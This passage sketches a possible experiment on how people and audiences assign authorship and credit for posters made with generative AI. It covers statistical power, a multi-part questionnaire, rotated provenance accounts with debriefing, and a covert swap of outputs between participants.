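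With 100 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups. They could adapt the questionnaire in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), which asks separately about ownership, control and authorship for each of the idea, the style, the process and the final result. Ana might rate herself high for the idea and low for the result, and a single question would not measure that difference.

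To find out how audiences assign credit, the researchers could show the finished posters to other people with an account of how each was made. They would need to rotate the accounts, so that the same poster was sometimes credited to the four words and sometimes to the sketch. Otherwise a maker might get extra credit for a prettier poster. The researchers would have to tell audiences afterwards that some of the accounts were untrue.

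The most revealing step would be to give half of the people in the first two groups, without their knowledge, a poster made from another member's prompt. Somebody who asked for a ferry and an empty pier would probably notice if they got a mountain railway, but somebody who asked for "dreamy retro" might well be delighted with the result of "soft vintage". According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), people's sense of agency with a generative system may depend on whether they can see their input changing the result. If the people who named a style felt as much authorship over a stranger's poster as over their own, that feeling would have come from having asked, not from anything in the picture.
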